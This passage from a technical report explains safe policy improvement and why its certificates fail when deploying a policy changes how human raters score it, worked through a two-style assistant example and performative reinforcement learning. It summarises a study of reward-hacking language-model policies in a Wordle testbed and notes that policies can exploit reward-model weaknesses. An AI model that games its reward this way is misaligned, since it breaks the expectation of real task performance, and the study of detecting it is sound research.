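# Off-policy safety guarantees when a policy changes its own reward-generating process

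## Certifying a new policy against the one in use

Safe policy improvement is a group of methods in reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour according to numerical scores. The operator of a running system has a log of its actions and the resulting scores. Without trying anything new on users, the operator uses this log to look for a replacement policy that will score at least as well, with a stated limit on the chance that it will score worse. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the problem as using a dataset and the policy in use to find a policy that improves on it with high probability. Researchers have tried such methods on advertising data, on medical datasets and on language models that learn from human feedback.

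The proofs assume that whoever assigns the scores will judge the same behaviour the same way after the new policy replaces the old one. When people assign the scores, that may be false, and the new policy may itself change how they judge.

### The assistant and its raters

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions from the public in one of two styles, A or B. For each question, the assistant picks a style at random, choosing A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. A person then reads the answer and rates it from 0 to 1. This example is far simpler than any real product, but it includes a counterpart for each of the basic terms.

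A *state* is the situation in which the system has to choose, here the question on the screen. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, here answering in style A or style B. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The probability of action a in state s is usually written π(a | s). This assistant's policy gives A a probability of 0.25 and B 0.75, whatever the question. The *reward* is the number that follows the action, here the rating.

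Real assistants choose among whole texts. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the user's prompt as the state and the complete reply as one action. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) do the same in a survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Grouping all possible replies into two styles reduces this enormous set of actions to two without changing the rest of the theory.

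A conversation may contain several answers, each with its own rating. The *return* is the sum of these ratings, usually with less weight on later ones: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Only the first rating counts at γ = 0, and all ratings count equally at γ = 1. To compare policies, an operator needs the expected return, J(π), which is the return policy π would earn averaged over the randomness in the questions, the choice of style and the ratings. Lambert's book explains that training from human feedback usually treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode and omits discounting. The two-style example does the same, so J(π) is the policy's average rating.

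A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, the rule for rewards, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward may depend only on the present state and action, so earlier events matter only if the state contains a record of them. For assistants, Liu and colleagues describe a common simplification, the contextual bandit, in which prompts arrive independently of one another. The two-style assistant is a contextual bandit whose state is the current question and does not include the answers the rater read earlier in the day.

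The *reward-generating process* is whatever turns behaviour into reward, such as the rules of a board game or, for the assistant, a group of people with their own tastes, instructions and limited patience.

### Why operators want assurance first

The company's log shows that style B earns better ratings on average than style A, and an engineer proposes a new policy that always answers in style B. The policy in use, which produced the log, is the *baseline policy*, and the proposed all-B policy is the *candidate policy*.

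The direct way to learn the candidate's average rating is to deploy it and wait. This is sometimes acceptable, but Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, start from applications in which running a bad policy is costly or even dangerous. Delays increase the risk because a bad update can stay in effect for a long time before anyone has grounds to withdraw it. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, note that operators often deploy a system on many devices at once and cannot patch it quickly, and that in crop management or clinical tests the result of a decision may take years to appear.

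*Off-policy evaluation* estimates one policy's return from data that another policy collected, so the candidate can be judged without running it. This is possible for the assistant because the baseline uses both styles, and the log therefore contains ratings of each. An estimate alone gives little assurance, since a short log can make a poor policy look good by luck. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) observed that earlier methods gave no measure of confidence in their estimates, and provided a lower bound on the new policy's expected return that holds with a chosen level of confidence.

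Reinforcement learning normally aims for the best policy available, but here the candidate only has to do as well as the baseline, because that is what a log can support. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, consider settings in which the experts who produced the data tried few alternatives and made systematic errors. Searching for the best policy there risks adopting one that performs worse than current practice. They add that real deployments are often incremental. Their method changes behaviour only where the log has enough cases to support a change and follows current practice elsewhere, which leaves a short list of changes that a clinician could review. Similarly, where the log has too few examples of an action, Laroche and colleagues' algorithm copies the baseline's probability of taking it.

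### What "with probability 1 − δ" means

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* the user chooses two numbers. One is a level of performance, and the other, δ, is the risk that the user will tolerate. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy whose expected return is below that level is at most δ. If the user sets the level at the baseline's own return, the requirement on a proposed candidate becomes

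J(candidate) ≥ J(baseline), with probability at least 1 − δ.

An *improvement certificate* is a statement of this kind that an operator computes from baseline data. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used δ = 0.05 and took the level from an estimate of the initial policy's performance. Some versions allow the new policy to fall short of the baseline by up to a small margin ζ.

If the data are insufficient to support the claim, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy, and the baseline stays in place. This option makes a strict guarantee possible with a finite log, but it also means the method may reject a good candidate for lack of evidence.

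The same construction applies to more than average performance. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) treats the guarantee of improvement as a special case of "Seldonian" algorithms, which let the user limit other kinds of unwanted behaviour with the same sort of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the framework to language models, limiting the expected harmfulness of their replies.

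The probability in the certificate comes from the randomness of the log. The baseline and any given candidate each have a fixed true average rating, though nobody knows it exactly. If other users had written in, or the draw between A and B had gone differently, the same procedure might have chosen another candidate or none. The probability that the baseline produces a log that leads the procedure to approve a policy worse than the baseline is at most δ.

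In simulation, researchers can generate as many logs as they need. Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset, trained a policy on it, and computed the policy's true performance, repeating this 100,000 times on various small environments. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, which shows the effect of unlucky datasets. Thomas and colleagues counted how often their algorithm wrongly approved a policy. They found no errors in a gridworld, which is a small maze on a grid, or in a digital marketing problem with data from a large company. In mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a slope, the error rate was below 0.6%, compared with the 5% that the guarantee allows.

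These are good tests of the statistics, but they don't test whether the source of rewards stays the same. Every step in the gridworld loses one point under any policy, and the maze's rewards can't change over time the way a person's responses might if they grew bored.

A certificate at the 95% level concerns the average, so it does not guarantee that 95% of users will get better answers. A user who dislikes style B may be worse off every time. The value of δ also does not limit the share of issued certificates that are wrong. If an operator keeps proposing bad candidates, few will be certified, but most of those certificates could be false.

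Testing several candidates on the same log can increase the chance of approving a bad policy. If each test can go wrong with probability δ and the operator accepts whichever of two candidates passes, that chance can be as high as 2δ, and a real search may consider thousands of candidates. Thomas and colleagues therefore split the log, using one fifth to choose a single candidate and the remaining four fifths to test it once.

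The probability in a safety guarantee can range over the logs that a fixed MDP might produce, which is the frequentist reading, or over the MDPs that might have produced a fixed log, which is the Bayesian reading. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian criterion, the probability given the log that the candidate does at least as well as the baseline. The choice affects how one computes and interprets a bound, but the problem of raters who change remains the same, because both readings assume that a single MDP produces the baseline's data and scores the candidate.

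### Good proxies and stable ones

The company presumably wants its assistant to give users correct and useful answers, but it records ratings because they are easier to collect. The *measured reward* is the recorded score, such as a rating, a click or a thumbs-up. The *intended outcome* is what that score is supposed to stand for.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the replies of many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions can change. The user preferred the second reply, which was also more up to date, so the measured reward and the intended outcome agree. But the label shows only which reply the user preferred, and a taste for longer or more cautious answers would have produced the same label.

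Developers often collect many such comparisons, fit a *reward model* that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then train the assistant to score well under that model. Lambert describes this as optimising a proxy for human preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that the trained policy may raise its score by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, without any real improvement. This is one reason developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The two-style example avoids this complication by using ratings directly from people.

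The measured reward can be a poor proxy even if it doesn't change over time. A rater who always prefers a confident tone will give high marks to confident errors, this year and next. A certificate about those ratings can be true without showing whether the answers are correct.

Even an ideal proxy does not guarantee that the same process will still produce the measured reward after deployment. Suppose the company cares only about how satisfied its raters are, so that the rating is the outcome it wants. If the raters judge style B differently once the candidate is live, the average rating may fall below the baseline's, which the certificate was meant to make improbable. This report is about that failure, in which deploying a policy changes the way its behaviour earns reward. It discusses the quality of the proxy where the two problems interact.

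Thomas and colleagues explicitly assume that the mechanisms that produce rewards are stationary, meaning that they do not change over time, and warn that the guarantees are only approximate where an application departs from their model. They also mention that companies commonly retrain the policy that selects advertisements every day to keep up with changing conditions. Fresh data help with changes that the policy does not cause, such as a new season or a story dropping out of the news, but they help less with changes that the new policy causes, because even a log that ends on the morning of deployment was recorded before that policy had any effect.

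This worry does not arise for many textbook systems. One of Lambert's introductory examples is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat affects the temperature by switching the heater on and off, but it does not change how fast the room warms or what earns a point. Raters, however, read what the assistant writes and remember it. In the log, they gave style B good marks while seeing style A in one answer out of four. Once the candidate is live and they see only style B, they tire of it and mark it down. The company's average rating may then fall, even though the log was accurate and the certificate was computed correctly.

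## How the certificate is computed and where it assumes a fixed reward

The company's log contains more A answers and fewer B answers than the all-B candidate would produce. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each logged answer so that the weighted log has the candidate's mix of styles. Thomas and colleagues built their lower bound in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* on this method. The whole calculation for the two-style assistant takes a few lines.

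### Reweighting the logged ratings

Suppose the log contains 20,000 rated answers, 5,000 in style A and 15,000 in style B. The A answers average 0.45 and the B answers 0.55, so the baseline's average rating is 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.525. For simplicity, we assume these are also the true averages.

Write π₀ for the baseline and π₁ for the candidate. The *importance weight* of a logged answer is the candidate's probability of choosing its style divided by the baseline's:

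w = π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s)

An answer in style A has a weight of 0 / 0.25 = 0, because the candidate never uses A. An answer in style B has a weight of 1 / 0.75 = 4/3. The analyst multiplies each rating by the answer's weight and averages the results over all 20,000 answers. The A answers contribute nothing and the B answers contribute 15,000 × 0.55 × 4/3 = 11,000, so the average is 11,000 / 20,000 = 0.55.

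Here the analyst could have just averaged the B ratings. The weights are useful when the candidate mixes styles or chooses between them based on the question. If a candidate used A for 10% of answers, the weights would be 0.4 for A and 1.2 for B, and the same procedure would give 0.54.

In a conversation with several answers, the weight is the product of these ratios over every step, and it multiplies the return of the whole conversation. The product can become very large or very small as conversations get longer. The same problem arises when the state has to include the rater's history.

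Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates are correct on average over all the logs the baseline might have produced. This requires the baseline to take, at least occasionally, every action the candidate might take. If the company invents a style C that never appears in the log, reweighting can't make up for the missing ratings. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and show that the estimate is then too low on average, because the missing actions count as zero. A candidate that split its answers equally between B and C would get an estimate of 0.275 however much people liked C. A lower bound computed this way is still valid, but it may be too low to justify any change.

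### Where the reward distribution cancels

The weight contains only the policies' probabilities of choosing an action, although a logged record also contains a question and a rating. To see why those can drop out, write down the probability of a complete record under each policy. Let d(s) be the probability that question s arrives. Let R₀(r | s, a) be the probability of rating r for style a on question s while the baseline is running, and R₁(r | s, a) the same probability while the candidate is running. The record then has probability

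d(s) · π₀(a | s) · R₀(r | s, a) under the baseline, and

d(s) · π₁(a | s) · R₁(r | s, a) under the candidate.

The exact importance weight is the second expression divided by the first. The d(s) terms cancel if the new policy does not change which questions people ask. The reward terms cancel only if

R₁(r | s, a) = R₀(r | s, a) for every question, style and rating.

The certificate assumes a fixed reward at this line. Under that assumption, the weight reduces to π₁(a | s) / π₀(a | s), which the company can compute exactly because it wrote both policies.

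The fixed-reward assumption is easy to miss because it is rarely stated separately. A Markov decision process has one rule for rewards by definition, so modeling the problem as an MDP already assumes that the rule is the same under both policies. The formula that Thomas and colleagues give for their estimator goes directly from the ratio of two trajectory probabilities to a product of action-probability ratios. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) defines the reward as a function r(s, a), which does not depend on the policy that is running. For longer sequences, the next-state probabilities also cancel, on the similar assumption that they are the same under both policies.

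If the equality fails, the correct weight includes the extra factor R₁ / R₀. The log provides no information about R₁, because nobody has rated anything while the candidate was running. An analyst who leaves the factor out is estimating

Σ d(s) · π₁(a | s) · R₀(r | s, a) · r,

where the sum runs over all questions, styles and ratings. This is the average rating that the candidate's answers would receive from the baseline's raters. The estimate of it is unbiased, and the bounds around it are sound. Subtracting the baseline's own average rating gives the *certified gain*, which is the candidate's return minus the baseline's, with both computed in the reward-generating process that the baseline produced. For the all-B policy it is 0.55 − 0.525 = 0.025.

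R₀ depends partly on the baseline. The assistant's state leaves out what the rater read earlier, so the 0.55 for style B is an average over whatever the raters had recently seen. Under the baseline, one answer in four was in style A, and a different mixture might have produced a different average for the same B answers.

More refined estimators have the same limitation. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of logged trajectories, which reduces the estimate's variance but introduces bias. Hanna and colleagues point out that with a single trajectory the weight cancels, so the result estimates the baseline's return and moves towards the candidate's only as the log grows. They also fit a model of the environment to the log and simulate the candidate inside it. Another of their methods uses a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines a fitted model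 with importance weights so that errors in the model affect the estimate less. These methods can extract more from a short log, but a model of ratings fitted to this log will still reflect only how people rated style B while the baseline was running.

### From an estimate to a bound

The company also needs to know how far the estimate of 0.55 could plausibly be from the true value. A *concentration inequality* limits the probability that an average of random quantities lies far from its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest of those that Thomas and colleagues compare. For n independent quantities between 0 and b, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

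true average ≥ observed average − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The margin is proportional to b, the largest value a weighted rating can take, and inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of ratings in the log. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many ratings.

For the candidate, b is 4/3, because a perfect rating of 1 on a B answer becomes 4/3 after weighting. For the baseline, b is 1, because every weight is 1. With 20,000 ratings and a 5% risk for each bound, the square root is about 0.0087.

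| | Baseline | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A and B | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 |
| Weights on A and B | 1 and 1 | 0 and 4/3 |
| Estimated average rating | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| Margin at 5% risk | 0.0087 | 0.0115 |
| Bound used in the comparison | upper, about 0.534 | lower, about 0.538 |

The candidate's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound, so the certificate passes. Each bound has a 5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, and δ = 0.10 for the whole comparison. A company that wanted 95% confidence overall could allow each bound a 2.5% chance of failing. The candidate's lower bound would then be about 0.537 and the baseline's upper bound about 0.535, so the candidate would still pass.

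With only 10,000 ratings and the same advantage in the log, the candidate's lower bound at 5% would be about 0.534, below the baseline's upper bound of about 0.537. The company would have to keep the baseline and collect more data.

The inequality also requires the ratings to be independent. If a few people rate thousands of answers each, their habits and moods make their ratings correlated, and the log contains less information than the same number of independent ratings would. The example treats all 20,000 ratings as independent.

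Rare actions make the margin much wider. If the baseline had used style B for only 5% of questions, each B answer would have a weight of 20, and the candidate's margin with 20,000 ratings would be about 0.173. The candidate's lower bound would fall to about 0.377, below the baseline's new average of 0.455, even though B would still be the better style.

Over a sequence of decisions, the largest possible weight can be far larger than any that occurs. Thomas and colleagues give an example from mountain car, using 100,000 runs of up to 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was around 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative.

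Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted return before averaging. A cap can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original one, and the formula no longer depends on the largest possible weighted return. Because a low cap discards too much of the return and a high one leaves the margin too wide, they choose the cap using one-twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. In mountain car, the best cap was about 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

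They also tested the method on advertising, using a simulator they trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. Over 20 advertisements, the baseline earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the candidate about 0.086. With 2 million simulated users, the candidate's lower bound at 95% confidence was 0.077, just above the baseline's return, and another 3 million users raised it to 0.0803. They then deployed the candidate in the simulator, and the new data supported keeping it. The experiment showed realistically how much data the method needs, but it was a weak test of whether the reward stays fixed. The simulator updates a user's features after every advertisement, so an early advertisement can affect later clicks, but the same fitted rule produces the clicks whichever policy is running.

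*High Confidence Policy Improvement* offers two alternatives to the capped bound that need less data. One is Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed. The other is the bootstrap, which resamples the log many times to estimate how much the average varies. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that uses either one "semi-safe", because its error rate can exceed δ. They compared the methods on artificial data with a long upper tail, running 100,000 trials at each sample size with an allowed error rate of 5%. The capped bound never failed, which shows how cautious it is, while the bootstrap failed about 5% of the time.

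They defend the t-test partly by arguing that, if the domain is changing, a false assumption of normality may be minor beside the false assumption that the environment fits their model. The same holds for the assistant, where a sharper inequality might take a few thousandths off the margin of 0.0115, which is little help if the raters' average for style B moves by several hundredths after deployment.

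### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB) limits which candidates an algorithm may choose, whereas importance sampling evaluates a candidate already chosen. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the statistical bootstrap.

The algorithm first estimates an MDP from the log, as Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) describe in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*. For each state s and action a, let N(s, a) be the number of times the pair occurs in the log. The estimated reward R̂(s, a) is the average of the rewards that followed the pair, and the estimated probability of each next state is the fraction of the N(s, a) occurrences that led to that state.

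The next step is to search for the policy with the highest return in this estimated MDP. Laroche and colleagues found in a small stochastic gridworld that an unrestricted search can select a very poor policy. Their baseline took some actions very rarely, so even large datasets contained some state-action pairs only once or twice. One or two lucky results can make a poor action look excellent, and the search then selects a policy that relies on it.

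SPIBB copies the baseline policy's probability for any action whose count in the data, N(s, a), is below a threshold m. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

In the assistant example, all questions can count as one state because the ratings do not depend on the question. With m = 1,000, both styles have enough data, and SPIBB chooses the all-B policy. With m = 10,000, the 5,000 ratings of style A are too few, so the new policy must keep using A for 25% of answers. That leaves 75% for B, so the algorithm returns the baseline unchanged.

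A variant lets the new policy use a rarely seen action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. It would choose the all-B policy at either threshold. In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, this variant usually performed better and was even safer, but their safety proof does not cover it.

The proof for the main algorithm is their Theorem 2. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return in the true MDP is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

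ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √(2L / m) − (estimated gain).

V is an upper limit on the size of any return. L is ln(2 · S · K · 2^S / δ), where S is the number of states and K the number of actions. The estimated gain is the new policy's return minus the baseline's, both in the estimated MDP. The first term allows for errors in the estimates and shrinks as the threshold rises. If the estimated gain is larger than this allowance, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

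The assistant has one state, two actions, V = 1 and γ = 0. At δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 5,000, which both styles meet, the allowance is about 0.18 and the estimated gain is 0.025. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the all-B policy is no more than about 0.155 worse than the baseline. To guarantee an improvement, the log would need about 260,000 ratings of each style, or more than a million in total at the baseline's proportions. Hoeffding's inequality gave a much stronger guarantee from 20,000 ratings because it was applied to a single comparison, while Theorem 2 covers long sequences of decisions with unknown transitions.

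In practice, researchers choose the threshold m by experiment. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds of 10 or 20 in some of their tests on small environments. In their gridworld, which has 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, a threshold of 20 makes the allowance in Theorem 2 many times larger than any possible loss. Their evidence that such low thresholds are safe comes from repeated simulations, all in environments with fixed rewards.

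### Admissible models centred on the baseline's reward

SPIBB belongs to a family of methods that consider every MDP reasonably consistent with the log. In their formulation, an *admissible* MDP must have a reward close to the estimate for every state and action:

|R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| ≤ e(s, a) · Rmax

where Rmax is the largest possible reward in absolute value. A similar condition applies to the probabilities of the next state. For the allowed error, Nadjahi and colleagues use

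e(s, a) = √(2L / N(s, a)).

With this choice, the set contains the true MDP, meaning the one that produced the log, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the assistant at δ = 0.05, the admissible average rating is 0.45 ± 0.045 for style A and 0.55 ± 0.026 for style B. If the company collects 100 times as much data under the baseline, the range for B narrows to between about 0.547 and 0.553. The extra data gives a more precise estimate of how people rate B under the baseline, but it will not move that estimate towards the average the same people would give B after seeing only B.

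More data can even exclude the process that will score the candidate. Suppose the raters' average for B would fall slightly after deployment, but stay within the ± 0.026 range. The model of the changed raters would be admissible at first, but only because the company had too little data to rule it out. As the log grew and the range narrowed around 0.55, that model would be excluded from the set, even though it correctly described how the raters would score B after deployment.

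A wide set would not solve the problem either, because of how SPIBB compares the two policies. The new policy π₁ must satisfy

J(π₁, M) ≥ J(π₀, M) − ζ for every admissible M,

where J(π, M) is the return of policy π in the MDP M. The same M appears on both sides. If the raters respond to the deployment, the baseline earns its return in one MDP and the candidate earns its return in another. Both may be admissible, yet the condition never compares the candidate's return in the second with the baseline's return in the first. In the two-style example, it checks whether a given group of raters prefers B to A. It does not check whether the raters will remain the same group.

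Other robust methods choose the policy with the best worst-case return over the admissible set. This is more cautious, but it can produce strange behaviour when data are uneven. In the gridworld of Laroche and colleagues, policies from one such method stayed in the centre of the grid instead of going to the goal. The dataset had the most transitions in the centre, and the errors there were smallest.

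Another experiment by Laroche and colleagues shows how much the methods gain from a fixed reward. SPIBB's theory requires the baseline to have collected the data. To test whether this matters, they used data from a policy that moved at random and kept the original baseline as the policy to improve on. Their algorithms still outperformed the alternatives, although they were no longer completely safe with low thresholds and very small datasets. In a gridworld, the data-collecting policy affects how often each action appears in the log but not what the action earns. If people supply the rewards, a different data-collecting policy may also change the rewards for the same action.

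### Coverage and effective sample size

Before trusting an off-policy estimate, analysts usually check *coverage*, the degree to which the baseline took the actions that the candidate would take. The baseline must at least give each of these actions a nonzero probability. This requirement is weak because an action with a probability of one in a million meets it but may never appear in the log.

*Effective sample size* is a more informative measure. It estimates how many logged records still contribute to the result after weighting:

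effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one record has almost all the weight, no matter how long the log is. The all-B candidate has 15,000 records with a weight of 4/3 and 5,000 with a weight of 0, so its effective sample size is exactly 15,000, or 75% of the log.

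*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory study posted on LessWrong in August 2026, tested this diagnostic on a small language model playing Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word. Green tiles mark correct letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark correct letters in the wrong place. The intended outcome was to solve the game quickly, but the measured reward was a deliberately flawed score that valued yellow tiles more than green ones. The log contained 2,000 games by a competent baseline that chose random words 15% of the time, so it had some chance of choosing any permitted word. Before looking at the results, the author decided to trust an estimate only if its effective sample size was at least 5% of the log.

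The estimates were accurate where coverage was good. For a policy that differed harmlessly from the baseline, the effective sample size was 0.64 and the estimated score was 0.397. When that policy actually played, it scored between 0.385 and 0.401. For a policy that was worse than the baseline, the effective sample size was 0.12, the estimated score was 0.365 and the actual score was 0.355. The company in the assistant example could therefore have rejected a candidate like this without deploying it.

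The study also evaluated three policies that engaged in *reward hacking*, which means they raised the measured reward while doing worse at the intended outcome. All three had an effective sample size of 0.00 to two decimal places. A policy that improved at both also failed the threshold, at 0.03, but its estimated score matched its real score of 0.492. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to distrust an estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is wrong or that the policy is hacking the reward. The study used one small model and a single random seed for the off-policy results. The hacking policies learned by imitating a scripted player because seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed.

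The Wordle score is also a fixed rule. A yellow tile earns the same amount whichever policy is playing, so the reward terms cancel exactly and any error must come from the weights or from chance. The game is therefore suitable for testing coverage, but not for testing how the diagnostic behaves when deployment changes the reward.

Effective sample size depends on the weights, which depend only on the logged actions and the two policies' probabilities of choosing them. The ratings are not used, so the company could compute the figure of 0.75 before anyone had rated any answers. SPIBB's count threshold doesn't depend on ratings either, since N(s, a) is the number of times the baseline took action a in state s.

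The company could also check the ratings, for example by testing whether the average for style B stayed the same from the first month of the log to the last. This would reveal raters whose standards were drifting for reasons unrelated to the change in policy. But the baseline used style A for a quarter of its answers throughout, so the average for B could be steady in the log and still fall once A disappeared. The all-B candidate would pass this check too. Its effective sample size would be fifteen times the threshold in the Wordle study, but none of the 15,000 ratings of style B would come from a period when the assistant produced only B.

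## When the reward depends on the deployed policy

Modeling raters who have read only style B requires a reward rule that can differ between policies. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) introduced such a framework in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. They fix the states, actions, discount factor and distribution of starting states, and let the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the policy in use. Each policy π then has its own Markov decision process, written M(π), which exists while π is running. Such a setting is *performative*, meaning that deploying a policy changes the process that scores it. Conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which M(π) is the same for every policy, as Chen and Huang (2025) point out in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*.

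A policy's return now depends on the process in which it is evaluated. The return V(π | b) is what policy π earns in M(b), the process that policy b produces. For the assistant, V(all-B | baseline) is the average rating that all-B answers would get from raters who see style A a quarter of the time. V(all-B | all-B) is the average rating the same answers would get from raters who see only B.

When the same policy appears in both places, the quantity is the *performative value* of that policy. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, explain it as a sequence in which the learner adopts π, the process changes to M(π) in response, and π earns its return there. This is the average the company will record after the switch, whereas importance weighting on the log estimates V(all-B | baseline).

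The framework makes two simplifications. First, M(π) depends on the policy but not on how long the policy has been running, so it describes raters who have already settled into their new habits. Real raters might keep giving style B an average of 0.55 for the first few days. Second, the distribution of starting states is the same under every policy. If the candidate policy attracts different users with different questions, the modeller has to represent that change through the transition probabilities or extend the definition.

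### Certified gain plus response

The company wants to know how much its average rating will change when it replaces the baseline b with the candidate π. This *realised gain* is V(π | π) − V(b | b). Adding and subtracting V(π | b) gives

V(π | π) − V(b | b) = [V(π | b) − V(b | b)] + [V(π | π) − V(π | b)].

The first bracket compares the two policies in the process that the baseline produced, so it is the certified gain. The second bracket is the *response term*, the change in the candidate's return caused by the process reacting to the candidate's deployment. The equation holds for any two policies and needs no assumption about the raters.

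An improvement certificate puts a lower limit on the certified gain. The certificate applies after deployment only if the response term is zero or too small to cancel that gain.

Other researchers have used the same split. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts the "performance difference term" and the "performative shift term". *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly propose replacements for their own policies. It defines a "direct" improvement, which holds the current policy's environment fixed, and an "actor" improvement, which lets the environment respond to the replacement. The difference between the two equals the response term.

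Basu and colleagues also divide the response into a part that comes from rewards and a part that comes from transitions. In the notation used here,

response term = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of { [change in reward] + γ × [change in the expected value of the next state] }.

The average is over the states and actions the candidate would encounter in the baseline's process, with later steps discounted. The value of a next state is the return the candidate would earn from that state after deployment. For the assistant, γ is 0, so the second part is zero and the response term is the change in ratings, averaged over the styles the candidate uses.

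In longer problems, the transition part can matter even if people's ratings of individual answers don't change. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves or refuses loans. The bank's gain from a repaid loan and its loss from a default are fixed. But the approval rate affects how much capital people have, which changes the average credit score of later applicants. A rule tuned to today's applicants then earns less on average than one that accounts for this shift. Similarly, users of an assistant might rate each answer as before but end their conversations sooner.

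### The result of deploying all-B

Mandal and colleagues illustrate their framework with a problem that has one state and two actions, whose rewards depend on how often the policy takes each action. The two-style assistant is a version of this example. Let θ be the share of answers in style A. The average ratings are

style A: 0.5 − 0.2θ

style B: 0.5 + 0.2θ.

Raters rate style B higher when they also see some of style A, and they rate A lower as it becomes more common. Under the baseline, θ is 0.25, which gives the logged averages of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. Under the all-B policy, θ is 0 and the average for B falls to 0.50.

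The three returns are V(baseline | baseline) = 0.525, V(all-B | baseline) = 0.55 and V(all-B | all-B) = 0.50. The certified gain is 0.55 − 0.525 = +0.025, and the response term is 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05. The realised gain is therefore −0.025. The company expected the deployed policy to raise the average rating from 0.525 to 0.55, but the average fell to 0.50.

Coverage is good, since the largest importance weight is only 4/3. The certificate is also true of the baseline's raters, who prefer an unbroken run of B answers to the mixture, but only while they aren't receiving B every time.

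More data would not have helped, because it only makes the certificate more likely to pass. The company would have done better with a shorter log of 10,000 ratings, since the certificate would have failed and the company would have kept the baseline.

The company might hope to limit the damage by moving only partway towards B. The table shows the outcome for several shares of style A, ignoring sampling error.

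| Share of style A | Certified gain | Response term | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +0.005 | −0.006 | −0.001 |
| 10% | +0.015 | −0.024 | −0.009 |
| 0% (all-B) | +0.025 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The certified gain ranks these candidates in the reverse of their true order. Moving any share x from A to B has a certified gain of 0.1x and a realised gain of −0.4x². In this example, the baseline has the highest performative value of any mixture, so every move away from it lowers that value. Mandal and colleagues chose their example to show that the policy retraining settles on can score lower than another policy, and here retraining would leave the all-B policy in place.

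The reward's response to deployment can also make a certificate too pessimistic. Suppose the company had started with A at 10%, where the average ratings are 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B and the overall average is 0.516. An estimate from the logged data would show a loss of 0.006 from raising A to 25%, because raters prefer B when A is at 10%. After deployment, the average would rise to 0.525, a gain of 0.009. Safe policy improvement would reject this candidate, so the company would not learn that it was better.

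Wang and colleagues simulated settings where other agents adapt to a new policy. They found many reversals, where a proposed update scored as an improvement in a low-compute evaluation but made the policy worse once the other agents had adapted. In Leduc poker, a very small version of the card game, 2.5% of the updates scored as improvements reversed when opponents adapted for one step, and 51.7% reversed when they adapted for eight. In 51 of 90 test cases across Leduc poker, another small poker game and a suite of multi-agent games, none of the updates that were best according to the low-compute evaluation were among the best after deployment.

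These figures do not measure how often safe policy improvement fails with people, because the evaluation used an easily computed stand-in score rather than a confidence bound from a log, and Wang and colleagues programmed the opponents to adapt. The difference between one step and eight suggests a practical problem for operators. A company that checks its ratings shortly after a switch may see the certified gain before most of the response has occurred.

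### Two worlds with the same log

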